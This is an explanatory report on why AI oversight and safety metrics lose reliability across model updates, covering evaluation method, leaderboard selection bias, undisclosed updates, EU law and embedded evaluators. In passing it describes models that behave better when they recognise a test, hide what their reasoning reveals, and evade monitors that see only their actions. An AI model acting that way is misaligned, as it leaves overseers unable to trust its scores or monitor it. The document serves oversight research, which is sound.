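Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend recording the judge's exact version and instructions before testing, and treating any update by its supplier as a new judge even if the name stays the same. In one audit they cite, rewording the instructions alone raised the share of suspected errors that a judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They suggest reviewing the scribe, the judge, its instructions and the mix of cases whenever disagreement passes a threshold, an old fault returns or someone reports serious harm. Nobody has yet tested these proposals as a complete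 system. If the review leads to a new judge, the developer should have it score some old output too, as with any revised metric.

### Tests that are too easy or too recognisable

A test saturates when systems score so well that it can no longer separate a better one from a worse one. Bakker and Louizos first compared two kinds of monitor on a saturated test, predicting which answer a model would choose in a quiz. Both kinds scored between 99.5 and 100 out of 100 on all six versions of the quiz, so the comparison showed almost nothing. Predicting which answer was *correct* was harder, with scores from about 84 to 99, and it revealed small differences between the monitors.

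The highest meaningful score is often below 100%. If 2% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, and one that scores 99% has probably learned some of the errors. For questions of judgement, the limit depends on how much people agree. Yang and colleagues measured this with a coefficient that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On one set of answers, people reached 0.92 and the best judge reached 0.75, so the judge could still improve. On another, people reached 0.56 and the best judge reached 0.62. A higher score on the second set might reflect a better judge or a closer match to one group's quirks.

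A measure of harm can stop distinguishing between versions of a system once scores reach zero. If a chatbot gives no harmful replies to 200 test prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and a version with half that rate could get the same result. One of OpenAI's monitorability scores had a similar problem.

A high score can also mean that the model saw the questions during training, which is called contamination. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list it among three hard problems in evaluating language models, along with validity and sensitivity to prompt wording. The usual check is to write new questions of the same type and difficulty. If a model scores 96% on the old questions and 81% on the new ones, it has probably memorised some of the answers. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues keep their questions private to prevent this. When a test has saturated, the developer should add harder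 questions but keep running the old ones, because a sudden fall on an easy test is still a useful warning.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 1% of the prompts it recognises as tests and to 6% of all others. If it recognises 30% of the test prompts, the measured rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 6%, or 4.5%. If the next version recognises 70%, the measured rate drops to 2.5%. The developer would think it had nearly halved the rate of harmful replies, although users would still get them for 6% of their prompts.

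Developers can check by rewriting the test prompts to look more like real requests, with natural spelling mistakes, irrelevant details and plausible file names. If harmful replies become more common, the original result was too optimistic. Developers can also compare the test with a sample of real conversations on the same subjects, much as OpenAI did for GPT-5's sycophancy. They can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested too, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

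This last check may be getting less reliable. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, introduced a report based on 25 expert interviews about how oversight could deteriorate. In December 2026 the institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee. These models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In simulations, newer models also evaded a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace reading the reasoning yet. A developer who finds fewer remarks about testing in a new version's reasoning therefore can't assume that the model recognises fewer tests, and should measure monitorability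 again after each update.

### Which check to use

Several of these problems can produce the same symptom, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort. Re-scoring saved answers takes almost no effort, and repeating a test on an unchanged system is nearly as easy. Human review takes the most effort, but it is the only check here that can reveal a fault the automated metrics were not designed to find.

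| Symptom | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The score jumps after an update, and answers have a new length or format | Score the saved answers with and without formatting, and reword the prompts | Report format and ability separately |
| The score goes up and down with no clear trend | Run the same version several times in one day | Set review thresholds outside the normal variation |
| The average is flat but users complain | Count changed outcomes on the same requests, and subtract the system's disagreement with itself | Read the changed cases, and add a metric for any group that got worse |
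| A few similar errors appear in several products | Pool the results for products that rely on the same capability | Look for a shared cause, such as very long inputs |
| An activation monitor raises fewer alarms after fine-tuning | Run labelled examples through the new model at the usual alarm rate | Convert the activations or retrain the monitor, then test again |
| An automated judge's scores shift | Have it re-score fixed answers with human labels | If the judge changed, restore the old one or start a new series of scores |
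| The judge's scores are steady but people find more faults | Have people review random new cases without seeing the judge's verdict | Rewrite the judge's instructions, and rely on human review until it passes |
| Almost every version gets top marks | Estimate the highest meaningful score, and try new questions | Add harder questions, and keep the old ones as a warning |
| The system does better in tests than in use | Make the test prompts more realistic, and compare them with similar real conversations | Build new tests from real tasks, and stop using the old score as evidence of safety |

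## Whether two categories of metric are enough

The checks above can show whether a metric still works after an update, but how far to trust a good score also depends on how the developer uses the metric. Gilbert and colleagues divide metrics into only two categories, but in practice developers use metrics in four ways, which put different amounts of pressure on them.

| Use | Effect of a good score | What increases the pressure |
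|---|---|---|
| Training | The behaviour that earned it becomes more likely | More training |
| Choosing | The developer picks that version over its rivals | More candidates |
| Gating | The version can launch, but gains nothing by scoring above the pass mark | More attempts |
| Watching | None, until someone acts on it | More decisions based on it |

A number used to train the system or choose between versions is a performance metric, and a number that people only watch is an oversight metric. A launch gate fits neither category well, because it isn't part of the reward but does determine which versions reach users. The Reward Report template puts pass marks under a separate heading, performance standards, where designers explain each standard's source and how they check it. Readers have to compare headings to find out whether the same number is also used to train the system.

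### How a metric moves between uses

A developer might measure how often its chatbot agrees with users when they are wrong, and use the result differently over the year.

| Month | Use | Agreement with false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| January | Watching | 12% |
| April | Gating, with a limit of 10% | 9% |
| July | Choosing the best of ten versions | 6% |
| October | Training | 2% |

The middle column shows that the July figure is probably too low by chance, and that by October the chatbot may have learned to satisfy the test without becoming more candid. Without that column, the figures look like steady progress.

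A metric can change category without anyone deciding that it should. A team that counts harmful replies with a classifier might start using the same classifier to remove bad examples from its training data. The count then becomes partly a training metric, although its definition stays the same.

Moving a metric back to oversight takes longer, because the model's weights still reflect the earlier training after the developer removes the metric from the reward. Later models may inherit the effects if they start from those weights or learn from the model's output. The changelog should therefore give the date of each move, the metric's old and new use, its last score before the move, and the number of candidates or attempts, which affects how much of a winning score is luck.

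### Choosing the best version is also optimisation

Suppose ten equally good versions of a chatbot take a test of 500 questions and each gets about 70% right, so the random error has a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the version with the highest score will on average appear better than it is by

$$\sigma \times e_n = 2 \times 1.54 \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

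Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error, and $e_n$ is the expected highest value among $n$ random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two candidates the overstatement is 1.1 points, and with 100 it is 5.0. The reported score has risen even though nobody has trained on the test and quality has stayed the same.

Choosing the top scorer does help when the versions differ in quality. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of ten will on average score 4.4 points above the typical version, with half of that lead coming from better quality and the rest from luck.

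Versions of one model usually make similar mistakes, so luck separates their scores less. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the overstatement for equally good versions becomes $\sigma e_n \sqrt{1-\rho}$. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, show that this correlation is easy to get wrong. In one family of small models, it was 0.90 across individual questions but 0.46 for the combined score on two tests, because the shorter test accounted for 91% of the combined score's random variation. For the ten equally good versions, the overstatement would be 1.0 point at a correlation of 0.90 and 2.3 points at 0.46. The combined score's correlation rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in the longer test instead of single questions, so any such correction is rough.

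Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried. Research cited by Yang and Chen found that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on a site that compares models head to head, and released the best. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related versions call for as much caution as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the 27 are.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the 173 models tested shared the top score of 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models again and measured how far each sample's winner exceeded its own score on the full test. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the top score was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less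 than 0.9 points. Each of the two tied models came first in only about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed model did so in 26%.

They checked the method by ranking the models on half of a test's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. A developer can use the same split without any statistics, by choosing a version on one half of a test and reporting its score on the other.

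### What this means for launch gates

A gate becomes much weaker if the developer also uses its questions to choose the candidate. Suppose the pass mark is 80, and ten versions all have a true score of 78, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each version has a 16% chance of passing, but the highest-scoring of the ten has an 82% chance. If the developer chooses that version and then tests it on new questions, its chance of passing is again 16%.

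The bias works the other way when a gate checks whether an update is better than the current version. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who chose the current version for its top score on a test. If the developer tests an update on the same questions, the current version's luck counts against the update, so a worthless update is less likely to pass. Reusing the test also saves work. The developer already has the current version's answers, so 256 new answers provide 256 comparisons. On new questions, both versions have to answer, so 256 answers provide only 128 comparisons.

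Their gate counts the questions on which the two versions differ. It approves an update only if the chance that luck alone would produce at least that many corrections is 5% or less. If 20 results change, for example, at least 15 must be corrections. The guarantee assumes that the developer decided how to train the update before seeing the test results. The gate also makes it harder for good updates to pass. In two experiments on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, it blocked harmful updates but didn't demonstrably lead to better final accuracy than a new test on the same budget.

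A system's quality can decline even when every update passes a sensible approval test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They consider a rule under which an update may be slightly worse on some measures if it is better on at least one. If the rule allows a loss of up to one point, an update could gain 0.1 points on helpfulness and lose 1 on safety, and the next could do the reverse. Both would pass, but the system would end up 0.9 points worse on each measure, and nine points worse on each after ten such pairs.

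In Feng and colleagues' simulations, simple rules for approving updates regularly let accuracy decline. Rules designed to limit bad approvals over the whole series controlled this problem while keeping most of the benefit of good updates. The simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same, but a chatbot's developer can't assume that about its users. In the example, also comparing each update with the original version, using the same margin, would block the third update.

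Repeated failures should also make a developer trust an eventual pass less. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that attempts by the same people using similar methods aren't independent, so each failure is evidence that the methods are poor. For instance, a developer might think it equally likely that its method produces safe versions 50% or 2% of the time. If the gate passes 90% of safe versions and 10% of unsafe ones, a version that passes on the first attempt has a 76% chance of being safe, but one that passes after five failures has only a 30% chance. The gate and the passing result are the same in both cases, so anyone judging the release needs to know about the earlier failures.

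### Whether a safety score adds anything to a capability score

The two-way split also leaves out whether a safety metric measures anything that a capability test doesn't. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this for dozens of models in *Safetywashing*, whose title is a term for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, giving more weight to tests that better separated the models. That score captured about 71% of the variation in results among chat models. They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, and −100% means they are reversed. Safety tests are scored so that higher means safer.

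| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Its replies suit human preferences | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
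| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety tests were closely related to capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

How a metric is calculated could matter as much as what it is meant to measure. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. But their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09 and 0.24, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

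A reader of the researchers' summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, objected that these correlations describe past models and may not be a property of the tests. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could be correlated even if neither causes the other. Choosing different models could also change the result. One of the researchers agreed with this last point, but defended the correlations as a starting point for working out which problems will persist as models improve. If developers train against sycophancy, as OpenAI later did, its correlation with capability could reverse without any change to the test. Ren and colleagues recommend reassessing safety tests as training methods change.

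The later paper *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) supports both their concern about formulas and the objection. The researchers ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test when they measured accuracy on both kinds of record, but only 0.16 when they measured the share of safe records that the model labelled correctly. Among the first nine models tested, the correlation for that second measure had been 0.85. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, also disappeared when the researchers compared 18.

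The standard R-Judge score had a more basic fault. A program that labels every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, without being more capable or safer than those models.

Safety also does not always improve with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability and how safely they behave. *UniSAFE* (2026) compared two versions of Show-o, a model that handles text and images. The newer version generated content better, but attacks on its text replies succeeded 54.10% of the time, up from 15.53% for the older one. The two versions are built on different language models, which may explain part of the increase.

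A safety measure that rises with capability is still useful for deciding whether to release a system. A medical chatbot that gives fewer false answers is safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. But a rise in such a measure is weaker evidence that safety work succeeded. If past versions gained eight safety points for every ten points of capability, a new version with the same gains has only followed the trend. If it gains 15 safety points for the same ten points of capability, the trend doesn't explain the other seven, which could come from better safety training or chance. The measure is also a poor warning of other harms, because it may keep rising while they get worse. A developer should record how closely each safety metric has followed capability, and monitor at least one that hasn't followed it closely.

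These comparisons cover models from many companies, whereas a developer usually chooses between similar versions of one model. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that the safest and least safe models kept their rankings across test setups, but those of fine-tuned models changed substantially. A small lead on one safety test is therefore a weak reason to choose one fine-tuned version over another.

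### Sorting metrics by subject as well as use

In their March 2026 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring by subject into six categories, which they derived from three workshops and 87 papers. Gilbert and colleagues sort metrics by use, so a designer can apply both schemes to the same metrics. The table applies both schemes to metrics for an imaginary chatbot.

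| Subject | Question | Metric | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Score on mathematics problems | Choosing |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Share of requests that time out | Gating |
| Human factors | Is it clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Thumbs-up share | Training |
| Security | Does it withstand attacks and misuse? | Share of jailbreaks that a classifier catches | Training |
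| Compliance | Does it follow laws and standards? | Share of data deletion requests met on time | Watching |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | None | – |

The subjects alone would show that there is no metric for large-scale impacts. The uses also show a problem with security, where the only metric is part of the reward and the developer has reserved nothing to check it. A similar table for BlenderBot 3 would have needed an entry for each use of its safety classifiers, which would have made any overlap easier to spot.

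The developer can go through the table again after each update. If the chatbot gains the ability to send emails, the security row needs a metric for emails that users never authorised. If the team starts choosing between versions by how rarely they time out, the table needs to list that as a second use of the operations metric.

Sorting metrics by subject can also correct for gaps in the research. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the material from published papers, so a developer who takes metrics only from the literature may neglect them. For functionality, Rao and colleagues found more interest in how to measure than in what to measure. They found the reverse for compliance, so a developer may need legal advice before filling in that row.

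The six subjects overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. The thumbs-up share could count as functionality or human factors, and which row it goes in matters little as long as someone measures both subjects. Misclassifying a metric's use does more harm because it leads people to trust the score too much. If a metric has several uses, the designer should list them all and judge the score by the use that puts people under the most pressure to improve it.

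## Who can check that a system or its metrics have changed

People outside a company rarely know how it uses each metric, or whether it changed one before publishing a good score. Some people think developers should be free to revise their own oversight metrics, while others think outsiders must control some of them.

The case for letting developers revise their own metrics is that they have more access than outsiders and can act faster. A company's staff can read a model's unedited reasoning, inspect its training data and rerun an old version. They can also fix a broken metric the same day. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how quickly the company's research was speeding up, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In eleven weeks, Cursor could produce about 370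 versions of its coding model. If outsiders had to approve every metric change at that pace, they would either delay the updates or stop reading the changes.

The argument for having outsiders check is that they are independent. When a developer revises its own metric, even an honest correction can look like an excuse, as Anthropic found when it narrowed its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. An outside group with its own test has no product to launch and can keep its questions from the people who train the model. But its results are useful only if it knows which system it tested, and outside groups usually can't determine that currently.

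### Matching a published test to the system in use

A reader of a safety report needs to know that the company tested the same system that now answers users. The term for an unbroken record connecting the two is a chain of custody. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit, looked for one in the public documentation of 13 providers. Seven were developers and six were hosting companies, which run models for customers. The audit looked for three things:

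- The safety evaluation names the exact version that the company tested.
- The API, the interface through which other software uses the model, shows which version is running.
- The provider explains which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or limit its earlier safety claims.

None of the 13 providers met the full standard. The audit also ran four small probes of deployed systems. The table shows what each probe examined and an error that this could cause in a metric.

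| Probe | What varied | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that redirect a risky request without refusing it | The type of safe response | A count of refusals misses these replies |
| DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints | The service running the model | A score from one service may not apply to another |
| Different languages in one deployment | The language of the request | Tests in English may not describe replies in other languages |
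| Repeated tests over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness | The date | A score may be out of date within a month |

Probing a system with fixed prompts can reveal a difference in its behavior but not the cause. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10 of 100 fixed prompts on Monday and 25 on Friday. The developer may have retrained the model, tightened a filter or sent the requests to another model. Without a record of which version answered, an outsider can't tell which safety evaluation, if any, still applies.

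### Updates that providers don't announce

In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall examined the same problem in more detail. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see without a matching public disclosure. Using public documents and ordinary API access, they scored nine developers on 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total. One person scored the developers and recorded a source for each answer, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When every developer scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

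The average score was 16.4, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. The developers were much better at publishing test results than at linking them to a particular version.

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Use versioned or dated names for models | 9 |
| Publish release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compare safety results between versions | 6 |
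| Flag changes relevant to safety in the changelog | 2 |
| Name the exact version tested | 1 |
| Let an outsider trace an API response to the evaluation of that version | 0 |

Anthropic was the only developer that named the version it tested, but its report on Claude Opus 4.7 gave some results as the maximum across several internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so readers can't tell which dated version produced the published scores.

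An unchanged name can also hide many updates. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. A company that tested the model once and built a product on that name could have relied on a version it had never tested.

Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so a low score means that outsiders would have trouble noticing a silent update, not that the developer made many of them. Better records are technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each version with a content hash, a code calculated from the version's contents. An evaluator who notes the code can check later whether the version is identical. A different code would show that something had changed, but the evaluator would have to test the system again to learn whether the change affected safety.

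Developers' terms of service may discourage such tests. On the study's broad reading, six of the nine restrict benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits it, while the other five have rules against building competing products that could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a rule in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test systems in good faith for research or auditing.

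They also propose three triggers for disclosure. A large change in capability, or in refusals on a fixed safety test, would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in replies to a large set of prompts would require new documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the amount of computation used for each answer, would require a public log entry.

At least two of the changes behind the Claude Code complaints would have required log entries, even though Anthropic's own tests initially missed the problems. But outsiders would still depend on the company to report such changes. The other triggers depend on tests that developers might learn to satisfy while the system's behaviour changes in ways the tests don't cover. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders hold private ones, though they don't expect this to fully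 solve the problem.

### What EU law requires after release

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. They must use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. Article 9 requires providers to review their risk management regularly and to test against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose.

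Under the EU AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA's change control plans allow a similar exemption.

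The Act therefore requires more than data collection, but it doesn't explicitly oblige anyone to revise a metric after an update. Suppose a provider retrains its recruitment software within the limits of its original plan. It has to monitor the results, but it can keep its accuracy metric if that still suits the purpose. If the provider starts using the software to decide whom to dismiss, it needs a new assessment. A metric designed for hiring would probably no longer be suitable, in which case the duty to choose suitable metrics would indirectly force the provider to revise it.

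These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Providers of general-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation up to date, and providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that the rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without making clear when a provider must disclose a change or test again. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, which mainly covers fine-tuning. Rewriting a system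 prompt uses no training computation, so such a threshold would miss it however much the chatbot's behaviour changed.

### What prevents outsiders from monitoring systems

Practical barriers remain despite legal duties. Rao and colleagues drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. They grouped the barriers that apply to every kind of monitoring under methods, visibility, the pace of change, incentives and resources.

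The most direct obstacle to checking a metric is missing information. Developers, hosting companies and businesses that build products on a model each have only part of what is needed. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Someone who can use a model only through its public API also lacks those samples.

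Even with full access, evaluators may disagree about what to measure. Workshop participants complained that different uses need different metrics, making common monitoring tools hard to build. They also had no agreed procedure for deciding how to handle an anomaly. Vendors release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Competition gives companies a reason to spend less on oversight, especially on transparency that mainly benefits the rest of the industry. Qualified staff and computing power are also expensive. The report records what participants and earlier papers described, so it can't establish which barrier hinders monitoring most.

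### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies began to address the visibility problem by bringing outsiders into their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when a company is using the model internally. These risks may also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can test through an API.

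Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements covering four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI can ask the organisations to redact confidential information or delay publication.

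| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
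| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A few models, selected internal alignment tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
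| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | OpenAI's general terms, with reports written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Under an extra restriction in its terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee mentioned that the company dropped a test after a poor result, Apollo would need the records or OpenAI's confirmation to publish that. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

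These terms are an improvement for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't "employee-like", and Mowshowitz argues that the arrangements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

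### Whether they could see a change in metrics

METR's study of Anthropic shows that insiders' data can help an outsider test a company's metric. METR reanalysed Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that 1.9 may be higher than 1.4 because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A reader who saw only the 1.9 figure wouldn't have known how much it depended on the choice of analysis.

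METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private report. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the estimate but gave a different impression, and readers couldn't have known this without the private report.

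The public still has to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK office, accepted that withholding the material made METR's work hard to verify, but said it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster.

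Redactions aren't always this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be that research speed is closer to a trade secret than the risks METR assessed.

Transluce's pilot comes closest to checking oversight metrics. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. In a single six-week visit, it can assess how good the tests are now, but not how they have changed, unless it also sees earlier versions. The larger assessment planned for early 2027 could provide the comparison. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused, but its published terms don't require OpenAI to tell it when a test changes. If OpenAI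 revised a test while using it on an internal model, Transluce couldn't publish its results for that model. The complete findings would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. A company could make such a claim about its metrics. Suppose it gives an evaluator the definition, use and latest score of each of its 40 oversight metrics. Six months later, the evaluator checks the metrics and reports that the company has changed three definitions, started using one metric in training and retired another after a poor result. The company could redact every definition and score from the report, and readers would still know which kinds of change to ask about. This is a suggestion for extending the agreements, and it would work only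 if the company disclosed all its metrics at the start.

It also wouldn't give the evaluator any power over the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and lacks independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its willingness to publicise Anthropic's redactions suggests that it isn't simply protecting the company, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to be cautious.

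Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a government guaranteed funding and access, a company could no longer end an inspection because it disliked the findings. Any such law would also have to specify who decides on redactions, since Anthropic currently interprets the categories that limit what METR can publish.
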